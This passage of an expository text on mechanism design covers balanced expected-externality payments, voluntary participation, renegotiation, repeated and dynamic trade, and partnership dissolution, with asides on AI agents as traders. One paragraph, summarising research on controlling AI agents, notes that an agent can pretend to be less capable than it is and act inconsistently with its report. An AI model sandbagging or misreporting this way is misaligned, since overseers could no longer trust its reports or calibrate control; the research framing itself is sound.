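| 0.3, 0.6 | No | −0.115, 0.115 | −0.018, 0.018 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | No | 0.15, −0.15 | 0, 0 |

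The second version reduces the seller's worst possible loss from 3/4 to 1/4, and in some problems it removes such losses altogether. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet give an example in which a participant who values the outcome at 30 has to pay 43 under the original formula, losing 13 while the other participant gains 53. Under the second version, they would gain 1.5 and 38.5. No one loses under this version if the difference between the two participants' expected gains never exceeds their total actual gain. Trade doesn't meet this condition when the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, because the total actual gain is zero whenever the seller keeps the good.

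### Who would refuse to take part

The expected-externality payments balance every time, whereas the entry fees described earlier cover the deficit only on average. But a party who knows only its own value expects the same payoff from either version of the mechanism as from the entry-fee scheme. Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with values above about 0.59 therefore still expect to lose, and in about 65% of pairs at least one party would rather not take part.

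The two worst-off types each expect to lose 1/12, and their losses sum to the required subsidy of 1/6. A lump-sum transfer only moves the loss from one side to the other. If sellers pay buyers another 1/12, every buyer is willing to take part, but a seller with value 1 now expects to lose 1/6, and every seller with a value above about 0.42 wants to leave. More elaborate transfers fail too, because they can change a participant's expected payoff only by the same amount for all its types. This follows from d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's proof that, under their smoothness conditions, all balanced, efficient and honest mechanisms differ from the original formula only by transfers of the kind described above.

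The parties also cannot let the reluctant types stay away and keep the same payments. The sellers who came would all have values below 0.59, but the payments are calculated for seller values up to 1. A buyer with value 0.5 would then gain about 0.133 by reporting 0.59 and only 0.106 by telling the truth.

In 1979 d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found it difficult even to conjecture when people would participate voluntarily at the interim stage, when they know their own values but not each other's. They did describe a case in which their payments would leave some people unwilling to participate. Myerson and Satterthwaite settled the question for bilateral trade in 1983. The mechanism therefore suits decisions people cannot opt out of, such as a local public project, and contracts the parties sign before they learn their values.

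### What the participants must believe

The formula assumes private values, meaning that each participant's value depends only on its own type. The designer must also know the prior, because every g_i is an average over it.

The third assumption is that types are independent. Suppose instead that a buyer with a high value has reason to think the seller's value is high too. Averaging over the original prior then gives the wrong estimate of the effect this buyer expects to have on the seller. The designer could calculate the payment from the beliefs that go with the reported type, but then the buyer could change which beliefs are used by changing its report.

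d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, replaced independence with a weaker condition. Their method starts from Groves payments, whose deficit or surplus depends on everyone's type. The condition, which they call condition C, requires that the participants can cover any such imbalance through payments that give nobody a reason to lie. It is exactly what a designer needs to be able to turn every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism into a balanced one.

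Condition C holds if one participant's type carries no information about the others' types. That participant covers the difference between the actual imbalance and the imbalance expected from its report alone. This difference averages zero whatever the participant reports, so covering it gives the participant no reason to lie. The others split the expected imbalance, which their own reports cannot change.

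With three or more participants and finitely many types, condition C holds for nearly all beliefs, in the sense that wherever it fails, an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities makes it hold. With two participants it holds only if their types are independent, so the general result does not cover a buyer and a seller whose types are correlated. Some correlated pairs can still balance their budgets. In *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1982) studied two participants with two types each, where each type makes one particular type of the other participant more likely, and equally so on both sides. Condition C fails, but this symmetry allows an efficient, budget-balanced mechanism with honest reporting, whatever values the participants place on the outcomes. They also proved that, with finitely many types and a common prior, the budget can always balance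 on average.

Exact balance is sometimes impossible even with more participants. *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2003) constructs a case with three participants, each with four possible types. Sixteen of the 64 combinations of types carry almost all the probability. Each type has one false report that would sometimes raise its payoff and never lower it, and no payments that sum to zero can deter all of these lies at once. Such cases are rare, and the paper describes finding them as harder than proving that balanced mechanisms exist.

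The latest work covers beliefs between full independence and full correlation. For three or more participants, *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes* (d'Aspremont and Crémer, 2024) groups each participant's types by their beliefs about the others. Bets on the others' reports can separate types with different beliefs, as in the mechanisms for correlated information discussed later. Types with the same beliefs value any such bet equally, so their incentive to report honestly has to come from an efficient decision rule, as in the original formula. The decision rule therefore needs to be efficient only within each group.

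### Equilibria in which participants lie

Honesty is optimal only if the others are honest, because g_i depends on the prior and not on what the others report. Suppose every seller in the uniform example reports a value halfway between its true value and 1. Buyers with values below 1/2 would then do best to report 0, and those with values above 1/2 to report 1. Under Groves payments, all buyers would still do best to report truthfully.

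Honesty is an equilibrium, but the same payments may have other equilibria in which participants lie and the outcome is inefficient. d'Aspremont and colleagues showed how to rule these out with three or more participants. Each participant reports its type and may also propose a bet on the others' reports, which the others fund in equal shares. The mechanism allows only bets that would lose money on average if the others were honest, whatever the proposer's type, so nobody bets in the honest equilibrium. If participants lie, their reports no longer follow the prior, and someone can find an allowed bet that wins on average. Doubling the stake doubles the average gain, so there is no best stake, and the lies cannot form an equilibrium.

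This works if different combinations of the others' types always have different probabilities, which is true of nearly all beliefs over finitely many types, including nearly all independent ones. It fails in a finite version of the uniform example with ten equally likely values, because a participant who reports them in reverse order produces the same frequencies as an honest one, so betting can't reveal the lie. The argument also depends on unlimited stakes. Limited funds would cap the participants' bets, and an equilibrium with lies might survive.

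### Public goods and common shocks

*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) extends the mechanism to people whose values depend on a common shock, such as a change in the economy, and are independent given the shock. In a large group with independent values, a planner can predict the average value almost exactly, and so loses little by deciding without asking anyone. A common shock makes the average uncertain, so the planner has to learn about it from the participants, however many there are.

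Hellwig's formula averages the balanced payments for each possible shock, weighting them by the shock's prior probability. He claims that the result is efficient, balanced and Bayesian incentive compatible, and that it satisfies the ex ante participation constraint but not the interim one. The reasoning is sound if everyone observes the shock before paying, because the payments can then use the distribution of values given that shock. It is less clearly sound for the averaged payments, because a participant's own value is evidence about the shock. The participant therefore assigns the possible shocks different probabilities from those in the formula, and Hellwig's proof does not seem to allow for this. With at least three participants and finitely many types, his conclusion is more likely to be right than his formula, because Condition C holds if one participant's beliefs about a third person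 are different for each value that participant could have, as they usually will be with a common shock.

Exact budget balance matters less in large groups. Hellwig shows that when the cost per person is fixed, the surplus from Clarke's version of the Groves mechanism shrinks towards zero as the group grows, because any one person's report becomes unlikely to change the decision.

### Whether AI agents could use the mechanism

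Software may be better able than people to supply the prior. d'Aspremont and Crémer point out that many online mechanisms run so often that they generate reliable data on the distribution of types. They also mention federated server farms, whose members share computing resources and want to keep money within the group.

Their paper does not discuss AI agents, but the mechanism's conditions suggest two difficulties. Agents that run on the same model or draw on the same data may form correlated estimates of a good's value, and if there are only two agents, condition C then fails. The agents must also be unable to withdraw once they know their values. However well an agent can calculate the payments, if it is free to withdraw, it will do so whenever its value leads it to expect a loss from taking part.

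## Agreeing on the mechanism before private information arrives

Buyers with low values and sellers with high ones refuse the expected-externality contract because they know their values when they decide. If the parties sign before learning their values, each expects to gain 1/12, so both have a reason to sign. They then report their values honestly and trade efficiently without outside money, even though every other premise of the theorem still holds. The difficulty is holding a party to the contract after it learns that it will lose.

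### Why early consent is easier to get

The interim constraint must hold for every value a party might have, while the ex ante constraint must hold only on average, so the gains of high-value buyers can offset the losses of low-value ones. Any mechanism that satisfies the interim constraint also satisfies the ex ante one, but the reverse is not true. Insurance depends on the same difference, because people buy it before they know whether they will need it, and anyone who knew they would never claim would refuse to pay.

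Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz described a simpler contract with the same effect in 1993. The seller learns s and names a price p, and the buyer then decides whether to buy at that price. The buyer also pays a fee that depends on p, whether or not it buys. In the uniform example, the right to buy at p is worth (1 − p)²/2 on average to a buyer who doesn't yet know its value, and the fee is that amount minus 1/12. (If this is negative, the seller pays the buyer.) On average, the seller therefore collects the whole gain from trade at p, minus a constant 1/12. It does best by naming p = s, and the buyer then buys exactly when b exceeds s.

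### Holding the parties to the contract

Once the parties learn their values, at least one wants to leave in about 65% of pairs, so the contract needs a penalty for leaving. If the parties can leave only before they report, a penalty of 1/12 is enough, because no type expects to lose more than that. If they can also leave after they learn the outcome, the penalty must cover the largest actual loss, which is 1/4 with the halfway-price version of the payments.

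Each party must be able to pay the penalty, and a court must be willing to enforce it. Courts sometimes excuse a party whose circumstances have changed. In the English case *Krell v Henry*, the court released a man from paying for rooms he had hired to watch a coronation procession after the procession was postponed. A buyer whose value has fallen to zero is in a similar position, and signing early would achieve nothing if courts released every such buyer.

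### Renegotiating the contract

Both parties might also agree to replace the contract after learning their types. A rule is *incentive-efficient* if no other incentive-compatible rule would make some participants better off and none worse off. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) gives an example where everyone may vote to replace such a rule. This can happen because incentive efficiency takes account of every type the participants might have had, while their actual types may prefer a rule that would have been worse for the others. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if it can resist unanimous rejection, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist.

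An ex post efficient trading contract does not have this weakness if utility is quasilinear. It gives the parties all the gains from trade in every case, so a replacement can't give one party more on average without giving the other less. Suppose they vote on cancelling the contract, with no trade and no payments. At first, buyers with values below 0.41 and sellers with values above 0.59 favour cancelling. But a buyer's vote matters only if the seller also votes to cancel, and such a seller has a value above 0.59. Against these sellers, only buyers with values below 0.24 would lose under the halfway-price version. Sellers can reason the same way about buyers, after which only buyers with values below 0.14 still favour cancelling, and so on until nobody votes to cancel.

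Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, apply this kind of reasoning to groups. They count a rule as rejected only if the vote against it is an equilibrium in which each voter accounts for what the others' votes reveal. By that standard, the threat to an efficient early contract is that one party will leave alone.

A rule can be durable even when another rule would make everyone better off. Legros (1989) gives an example from Holmstrom and Myerson. Two people are each equally likely to be type a or type b, and they must choose decision A or decision B. A always gives each of them 2, while B gives each of them 3 if their types match and 0 if they don't. Choosing B exactly when the reported types match would give each person 2.5 on average, yet the rule "always choose A" is durable. If both expect the reports under the new rule to be random, they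 expect only 1.75 from it and vote against it. Legros proposes a stricter test, under which no equilibrium of a vote on any alternative may give any type more than the existing rule does.

In both tests an outsider proposes the alternative. *Resilient Allocation Rules for Bilateral Trade* (Lagunoff, 1995) instead studies rules that survive when the traders themselves can propose and counter-propose new mechanisms.

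The parties may also want to renegotiate after the mechanism has produced an outcome. They have no reason to if the outcome is efficient, but the second-best mechanism's outcome often isn't. A buyer with value 0.6 and a seller with value 0.4 don't trade under it, although both would gain at a price of 0.5. If the parties expect to renegotiate, they have different incentives when they first report.

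*Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation* (Evans and Reiche, 2013) finds that some mechanisms still work when the seller can renegotiate. In the model, the buyer has private information, called its type, and the seller's payoff is common knowledge. After the buyer reports a type, the seller can propose new terms, which the buyer can accept or reject in favor of the original outcome. If the report revealed the buyer's true type, the seller could use it to take all the remaining surplus. Buyers therefore randomize between reporting their true type and reporting lower ones. Because the seller can't tell which buyers have understated their type, its best response is to offer the original mechanism again, and each buyer then chooses the outcome designed for its true type. This works, roughly, if the quantity traded rises with the buyer's type but not too steeply, and if every type gets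 at least as much as the seller would have offered without the mechanism.

Parties could try to rule out renegotiation by promising to pay a third party a large sum if they ever change the contract. But Cramton and Palfrey (1990) point out in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* that the third party would accept a small fee to waive this payment, since it gets nothing if the contract stays as it is.

### Negotiating after private information arrives

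The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who starts with the legal rights. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, Crawford (1985) examines how far this holds when people have private information. He describes arguments that people who choose a mechanism before learning their types can reach an incentive-efficient outcome. If they choose it afterwards, their proposals and responses can reveal information, which may limit what they can agree on.

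Crawford also shows that under at least one set of rules for choosing the mechanism, late negotiation achieves the same incentive-efficient outcomes as early commitment. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies whenever each party can fall back on no trade, because bargaining over mechanisms is itself a bargaining procedure. Crawford's rules could therefore produce efficient trade between a buyer and a seller only by removing that fallback for some types.

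Cramton and Palfrey examine what the parties learn when one of them refuses to sign. In their model, the parties know their own types and vote on a proposed mechanism, and if anyone refuses, they play a different game. When the alternative is no trade, a party that refuses gets a payoff of zero regardless of what the others infer from the refusal, so the usual interim constraint applies. In other cases, the payoff from refusing depends on what the others infer.

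In their main example, two firms consider forming a cartel. Each firm's cost is private and uniform on [0, 1]. If a refusal revealed nothing, every type would join. Even the type that gains least, with a cost of 0.22, expects a profit of 0.0999 from the cartel and 0.093 from competition. But low-cost firms have the least to gain from the cartel, so the other firm would take a refusal as a sign of low cost and cut its expected output from about 0.17 to 0.11. This makes competition more profitable for the firm that refused. Firms with costs below 0.444 now prefer to refuse and the rest still prefer to join, so the other firm's inference is correct and the cartel fails. Cramton and Palfrey call a mechanism *ratifiable* if it passes this test.

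Inferences from a refusal can also make agreement easier. Suppose a buyer and a seller can respond to a refusal by paying an arbitrator to verify both values and split any gains equally. The seller most tempted to refuse is one who values the good highly. A refusal therefore suggests to the buyer that there is little to gain from trade, which makes the buyer less willing to pay for arbitration. This makes refusing less attractive, so more mechanisms satisfy the participation constraint.

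Offers can also reveal partial information about players' types. Celik and Peters show in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that this lets players who offer each other conditional contracts achieve more than a central designer who can't punish them for staying out.

### Partial knowledge at signing

Parties often have some idea of their values when they sign. Suppose each party's estimate is uniform on [0, 1]. With probability q the estimate is right, and otherwise the true value is a new, independent draw from [0, 1]. Both learn their true values after signing.

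A buyer whose estimate is 0 expects to lose 1/12 if the estimate is right and to gain 1/12 on average if it is uninformative. If q is the probability that the estimate is right, the buyer's overall expected gain is (1 − 2q)/12, as is that of a seller whose estimate is 1. So everyone signs if the estimates are right no more than half the time. If they are right 80% of the time, buyers with estimates below about 0.35 refuse.

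Different payments would not help, because any true value can follow any estimate. If the terms depended on the estimate, everyone would claim the estimate with the best terms. The smallest subsidy that restores efficient trade is (2q − 1)/6, which reaches the familiar 1/6 when the parties know their values exactly.

The buyer and seller may also differ in how much they know. If their estimates are right with probabilities q and r, efficient voluntary trade is possible exactly when q + r is at most 1. A seller who knows its value perfectly can therefore trade efficiently with a buyer who knows nothing. In the contract where the seller names a price, the fee is then the full (1 − p)²/2, the buyer breaks even on average, and no seller loses.

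Efficient trade is harder to achieve when the parties' estimates rule out part of the range. Suppose each party knows only whether its value lies in the lower or upper half of [0, 1]. A lower-half buyer expects a rent of 1/24, so its entry fee can't exceed that amount. The contract can charge upper-half buyers 1/12, but at any higher fee they would pose as lower-half buyers. With matching fees for sellers, the contract collects 1/8 on average. Efficient trade requires 1/6, so the contract can't achieve it even though each party has only a rough idea of its value.

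### Investment after signing

An early contract can also encourage the parties to invest. Suppose a buyer can spend 0.1 to raise its value from 0.5 to 0.7 before the seller learns s. The investment is worthwhile because it increases the expected gains from trade by 0.12, from 0.125 to 0.245. But if the parties plan to split the gains equally once they know both values, the buyer receives only 0.06 of the increase and doesn't invest. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

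Under the expected-externality contract, when the buyer's value rises, its payoff rises by as much as the expected gains from trade, so it receives the full 0.12 and invests. William Rogerson showed in 1992 that such contracts can solve the hold-up problem when each party's investment affects only its own value. The parties must calculate the payments using the distribution of values that efficient investment produces.

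The incentive disappears when one party's investment benefits the other. If the seller could raise the buyer's value from 0.5 to 0.7, the buyer would receive the entire 0.12 gain, so the seller wouldn't spend anything. Patrick Schmitz (2002) studied a related case in which the seller's hidden effort affects the buyer's private value, and found that efficiency is possible only under some conditions. More opportunities to trade don't necessarily help. In *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, Watson and Wignall (2010) find that when the seller's investment benefits the buyer and cannot be verified, the parties can achieve the same outcomes whether they have one chance to trade or can trade in any one of infinitely many periods.

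### When an AI agent could sign

The conditions above suggest who could sign early for an AI agent, although these are inferences, not experimental findings. A fresh copy of a model without instructions doesn't know what a trade is worth to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. This ignorance doesn't help if the principal decides whether the copy signs. A principal who already knows the trade is worth little to it won't let the copy sign, so the interim constraint returns. The other party also can't tell from the copy's ignorance whether the principal was ignorant, because the principal could have learned the trade's value before starting the copy.

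The cost of having an agent do a task depends largely on abilities it acquired in training, which its developer may already have measured. To agree on a mechanism before getting this private information, a developer who sells such work would have to sign before testing the model, or before anyone knows what the task will be.

A principal could sign early enough if the contract covered trades it can't yet foresee. For example, a company might join a platform whose rules govern all its agents' future purchases of computing time, while it has only a rough idea of what any particular hour will be worth. Losing future business on the platform would add to the penalty for leaving.

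A developer could instead configure every copy of a model to accept the mechanism. The developer wouldn't know any user's value, so it could judge the contract ex ante. But users who expected to lose could switch to another model, and the values of those who remained would no longer follow the prior used to calculate the payments.

An agent that signs for itself needs assets that it would forfeit by breaking the agreement. If it has none, someone has to deposit the penalty before its principal learns the value. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes another method, in which a player commits to a strategy by giving an agent irreversible instructions to follow it. A principal could instruct an agent to join the mechanism and make every required payment, then tell the agent the value later. The principal would have no reason to misreport the value, because an honest report is optimal.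 But the commitment would fail if the principal could switch the agent off or empty its account.

Replacing the third party in Cramton and Palfrey's example with a program that held the deposits could make bribery harder, if the program's code didn't allow it to waive the penalty. The parties could still make a side agreement that the program couldn't detect.

Agents whose principals already know their values need another solution. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that if players can make their commitments and disclosures depend on each other's, they can achieve every ex post efficient outcome that is acceptable at the interim stage. The paper describes these abilities as beyond the AI systems of its time.

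## Repeated trade and dynamic mechanisms

An early contract needs a court or a deposit to keep a party from backing out once it learns it will lose from the trade. A buyer and a seller who expect to deal with each other again may need neither, because a party that walks out of today's trade also gives up its gains from later ones. If those gains are large enough, both parties will trade efficiently without outside enforcement.

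### How patient the parties must be

Suppose the buyer and seller of the uniform example meet every period to trade a new, perishable good, and each draws a new value every time, independent of all earlier ones. Their *discount factor* δ is what a gain of 1 next period is worth to them now. It can also reflect the risk that the relationship ends. If they care equally about every period but have a 10% chance of never meeting again after each one, δ is 0.9. All future periods together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times the average gain from one period.

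In each period they use the balanced expected-externality payments, which give each party 1/12 on average. Suppose a party can quit only after learning its value and before reporting it. The worst-off types expect to lose 1/12 today. They stay if

(1/12) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/12

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. Honest reporting remains optimal because today's report has no effect on later periods.

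A party is harder to keep in the arrangement if it can also quit after seeing the outcome. Under the original payments, a seller can lose up to 3/4 in a single period. To keep the seller from quitting, future trade must be worth at least nine periods of average gains, so δ must be at least 0.9.

The second figure depends on the payments. Under the halfway-price version, nobody who reports honestly loses more than 1/4, which is three periods' average gain, so a δ of 3/4 is enough. At this δ, no plan to lie and then quit if the lie turns out badly does better than honesty. The first figure can't be lowered, because no balanced and voluntary mechanism is efficient here if δ is below 1/2.

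### Insurance and credit

Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, set a stricter standard, under which each party must be willing to report honestly even if it knows the other's current value, and to stay even after seeing the outcome. Their solution is the entry-fee scheme described earlier, which combines Groves payments with a fixed fee per party (1/12 in the uniform example). Neither party can lose more than the fee, so a δ of 1/2 is again enough.

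But these payments balance only on average. The parties pay in 1/6 when they don't trade and take out 0.63 when b exceeds s by 0.8. An insurer has to absorb the difference, and the accumulated imbalance eventually exceeds any limit the insurer might set. If the budget must balance exactly in every period, no value of δ allows efficient trade under Athey and Miller's standard. With uniform values, the best the parties can do, however patient they are, is trade at a fixed price of 1/2 whenever both accept it.

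A joint credit account with upper and lower limits does better. Athey and Miller adjust the payments so that the parties tend to deposit money when the balance is low and withdraw it when the balance is high. In one version, the parties forgo some trades near the limits. In the other, they always trade efficiently, but in the uniform example this requires a δ of at least 0.93 and a much larger account.

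| Scheme | δ | Share of gains captured | Average account balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/2 | any | 75% | none |
| Account, nearly efficient | 0.67 | 90.1% | 1.70 |
| Account, nearly efficient | 0.95 | 98.9% | 4.30 |
| Account, fully efficient | 0.95 | 100% | 18.76 |

The parties need collateral equal to the average balance. Since efficient trade yields 1/6 per period, full efficiency requires collateral worth about 113 periods of gains. The scheme also assumes that the parties don't collude against the bank by withdrawing the maximum every time.

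The account's rules depend on the exact value of δ because they must compensate a party whenever the account moves into a phase with lower future payoffs. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) calls common knowledge of the exact discount factor a strong assumption and studies strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. The fixed payments in the uniform example likewise work for any δ above the threshold.

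### Balancing the budget as information arrives

Expected-externality payments stop working if values persist or the parties learn them at different times, because one party's report can then reveal something that matters to the other's next report. Suppose the seller learns and announces s on Monday. On Tuesday the buyer learns and announces b, and they trade if the announced b exceeds s. The one-period formula charges a buyer who reports b an amount b²/2, which is an average over all the values the seller might have. But this buyer already knows s, so the cheapest way to get the good is to report a number just above s. If s is 0.8, the buyer then pays about 0.32, so every buyer with a value above 0.32 does this.

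Charging the buyer s whenever it buys would make the buyer honest again. But if the seller receives that money, its announcement on Monday sets the price it gets on Tuesday. A seller with value 0.2 would then do best to announce 0.4.

Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, solve this with the *balanced team mechanism*, which pays each party for the change that its latest report makes to the others' expected payoffs. In the example, the seller's expected cost after Monday is s(1 − s), so on Tuesday the buyer pays s² if it buys and receives s(1 − s) if it doesn't. Buying still costs the buyer s more than not buying, so the buyer reports honestly. But the payment now averages zero whatever the seller announced, so the seller has no reason to distort its announcement. The seller's incentive to report honestly comes from a separate payment on Monday, which equals the buyer's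 expected benefit from the announced value.

The same correction works over many periods and keeps the budget balanced in each, but it doesn't by itself make participation voluntary. Athey and Segal show that parties who are patient enough will stay in every period if the relationship has no fixed end, each party has finitely many possible values, and the effect of today's values on later ones fades. The equilibrium still relies on each party expecting the others to be honest, and *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) criticises it as fragile, especially with three or more participants.

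### Values that persist

How patient traders must be depends on how long their values last. *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade* (Skrzypacz and Toikka, 2015) derives an exact condition from the total gains that the most pessimistic type on each side expects from efficient trade over the whole relationship. Efficient trade without a subsidy is possible if and only if these two expectations add up to at least the average total gains. If they fall short, the difference is the smallest subsidy that would restore efficiency.

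If values are redrawn each period, a buyer with value 0 today expects no gain today and average gains from tomorrow on, which are a share δ of the total. The same holds for a seller with value 1 today, and the two shares add up to the whole when δ is 1/2. If values never change, these traders expect no gain in any period, so repetition does not remove the one-period impossibility.

Skrzypacz and Toikka also work out the cases in between. Suppose that in each period the buyer draws a new value with probability ρ_B and otherwise keeps the old one, and the seller does the same with probability ρ_S. The condition becomes

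√(ρ_B ρ_S) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

With a δ of 0.9 and equal probabilities, each party must draw a new value at least once every nine periods on average. If the seller draws a new value every period, the buyer needs to draw one only once every 81 periods on average. But persistence isn't always harmful. If a low value today means a high one tomorrow, even the most pessimistic type can expect to gain soon.

A shorter gap between trades raises δ but also gives values less time to change, which limits the benefit of trading more often. In this model, very frequent trade is efficient only if the geometric average of the rates at which the two values change is at least as high as the parties' discount rate. If values change once a year and the discount rate, including the risk of a breakup, is 200% a year, trade isn't efficient even if it happens every second.

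A party may also know more than its current value. In one example, values are drawn anew each period, but each party privately knows whether its own tend to be high or low. If these tendencies are moderate, the required δ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If they are strong enough, no δ below 1 is sufficient, because a seller whose costs are usually high expects to gain too little from the relationship.

The condition applies to contracts that the parties can't leave after the first period. It also applies to contracts they can leave at any time, if an outsider absorbs the budget imbalances. If they can leave and the budget must also balance every period, a similar condition generally has to hold after every history. A known last period makes this impossible, because the original theorem applies in that period, when the parties have no future trade to lose.

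### Sharing a resource over time

In some dynamic problems, even impatient participants are willing to stay in the mechanism. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends Clarke's payments to participants who receive information over time. In each period, a participant pays an amount equal to what the others lose, now and in the future, because of its effect on the current decision.

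Suppose three users each need a computer for one period, their tasks are worth 4, 3 and 2, and δ is 0.9. It is efficient to run the tasks from most to least valuable. Without the first user, the other two would get 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. With the first user ahead of them, they get 4.32, so the first user pays the difference, 0.48. In a one-time auction the first user would have paid 3, but here the others only have to wait. The second user pays 0.2 for delaying the third, who pays nothing.

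In each period, honesty is optimal for each participant as long as the others remain honest, even if that participant knows everyone's current information. No participant ever wants to leave, and the mechanism never needs a subsidy. It allows participants to arrive or depart at random, and the organiser only has to commit to the current period's payments.

As in the one-period case, the mechanism needs no subsidy because none of the users owns the computer. Between a buyer and a seller, the Groves mechanism would again run a deficit.

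### Quotas on reports

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that a designer can also discourage misreporting without incentive payments by linking many decisions through a quota. The quota requires each participant to report each type about as often as the prior predicts.

Suppose the buyer's value is 1 or 4 and the seller's is 0 or 3, all equally likely. They trade whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, at the price halfway between their reports. In a single deal, a buyer with value 4 expects to gain 1.25 by reporting honestly and 1.75 by claiming a value of 1. Now suppose they make 100 deals, and each must report its high value in 50 of them and its low value in the other 50. A buyer who claims 1 in a deal worth 4 must then claim 4 in some deal worth 1. Its average total payment for the two deals stays the same, but it now always gets the good it values at 1 and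 gets the good it values at 4 only half the time. The buyer loses 1.5 on average by swapping the reports, so it does better by reporting honestly.

The quota forces some false reports, because a party will rarely have exactly 50 high values in 100 deals. On average each party must misreport about 4 values in 100, or about 40 in 10,000, so the share shrinks as the number of deals grows. Parties are also more willing to participate, because nearly everyone's values over many deals are close to average. But the quota must match the true frequencies. With a quota of 50 in 100, a buyer whose value is 4 in 80% of deals would have to misreport about 30 values. Persistent values can also force misreports, because a long run of high values can exhaust the quota.

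Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, find the best mechanism when one person learns their values over time and a planner can use only future allocations as incentives. In each period the planner can supply a unit that is worth more than its cost if the person's value is high and less if it is low. The person wants the unit either way. Under the best mechanism, the person has a budget, measured as the number of units they may claim in a row without justification. Claiming a unit reduces the budget by one, while forgoing a unit can raise or lower it.

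At first the person claims units only when their value is high, which is efficient. Eventually the budget reaches one of its limits, and from then on the planner supplies the good either always or never. Efficiency declines over time and is lower when values are more persistent, although it approaches the ideal as δ approaches 1. If transfers were possible, a fixed price between the two values would achieve efficiency forever.

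### Rare deals, vanishing partners and AI agents

Repetition can't support a deal much larger than the ones that follow it. If one deal in the uniform example is k times the usual size, its worst-off types expect to lose k/12, so they stay only if k is at most δ/(1 − δ). A pair with δ = 0.9 can manage a deal nine times the usual size, but not a merger or a one-off licence worth a hundred ordinary deals.

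The closest AI research concerns control, not trade between equals. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models a designer who delegates tasks to an AI agent with private goals, abilities and beliefs, all of which may change over time. The designer can make the agent's future access to tools, computing power or deployment depend on its record. This gives the agent an incentive, as future gains do in repeated trade. As in Skrzypacz and Toikka's model, persistent private information makes the problem harder, because a report today also affects what the agent can expect later.

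Tian adds two difficulties. An agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, though not always more capable, and it may act inconsistently with its report. In a worked example, the distortion caused by the agent's initial private information shrinks steadily over time, while the distortion needed to control hidden actions may not. Tian's designer can commit to rules and restrict what the agent can do, whereas a trading partner can usually only stop trading.

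The mechanisms above suggest that, for AI agents, keeping the same account matters more than keeping the same model. The principal bears the gains and losses, so replacing the model needn't reduce δ if the new one takes over the same account, record and obligations. Replacement could help, since a new model may have different costs and so make the seller's value less persistent. But if each replacement starts a new account, it ends the relationship. With replacements every six months on average, both sides' values would have to change at least about twice a year for these mechanisms to work, however fast the agents traded.

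If agents can be copied, their partners can't count on the threat of exclusion, because an agent can quit after a bad draw and return the next day under another name, having lost almost nothing. Quotas would fail too, because a buyer could start a new copy whenever the old one ran out of low reports. A platform could link all copies to one principal, or require each newcomer to post a deposit as large as the loss it might want to escape.

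An agent that is reset between deals won't remember who quit or how much of a quota remains. A shared ledger could record this, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to care about later deals. That reason has to come from the agent's instructions or from a principal who will still be there to benefit from those deals.

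## Shared ownership and the dissolution of partnerships

A buyer and a seller who meet only once and already know their values can still trade efficiently without a subsidy if each owns part of the good beforehand. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that one party owned all of it. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, dropped that assumption and asked when joint owners can transfer an asset to whichever of them values it most. Their examples include a divorcing couple with a house and heirs with a farm. They still required honest reports, a balanced budget and voluntary participation at the interim stage, and found that the partners can meet all three requirements if no single share is too large.

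### Why shared ownership lowers the rents

Suppose two partners own shares r and 1 − r of an asset, and each partner's value for the whole asset is uniform on [0, 1]. If a partner with share r and value v refuses to take part in an efficient mechanism, they keep a share worth rv to them. If they take part, they get the whole asset with probability v, the chance that the other partner's value is lower.

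As a partner's value v rises, its payoff from taking part rises at the rate v, and its payoff from staying out rises at the rate r, its share. The gain from taking part therefore shrinks until v reaches r and grows after that, so the worst-off type is the partner whose value equals its share. This partner expects to end up with the share it started with. A partner that expects to buy wants to understate its value, and one that expects to sell wants to overstate it. The worst-off type expects to do neither on balance, so it gains nothing from lying and needs no rent to be honest.

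A partner who owns a share r and values the asset at v needs a rent of (v − r)²/2. This averages 1/6 for a sole owner or a pure buyer, as in the original theorem, but only 1/24 for a partner with a half share. The gains from trade average 1/6 however the partners divide the asset, because it is worth 1/2 on average under any division and 2/3 on average to the partner who values it more. The two partners' rents add up to 1/3 − r(1 − r) on average.

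| Shares | Gains from trade | Total rents | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.043 |
| 79% and 21% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.167 | 0.243 | −0.077 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.167 | 0.333 | −0.167 |

Two partners can therefore dissolve the partnership efficiently if the larger share is at most about 79%. Above that they need a subsidy, which grows to 1/6 when one partner owns everything.

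### The condition for any number of partners

Now let n partners draw their values independently from the same distribution F. A partner with value v gets the asset with probability G(v) = F(v)^(n−1), the chance that all the others have lower values. The worst-off type of partner i is the value v_i* at which G(v_i*) = r_i. Cramton and colleagues prove that efficient dissolution is possible if and only if

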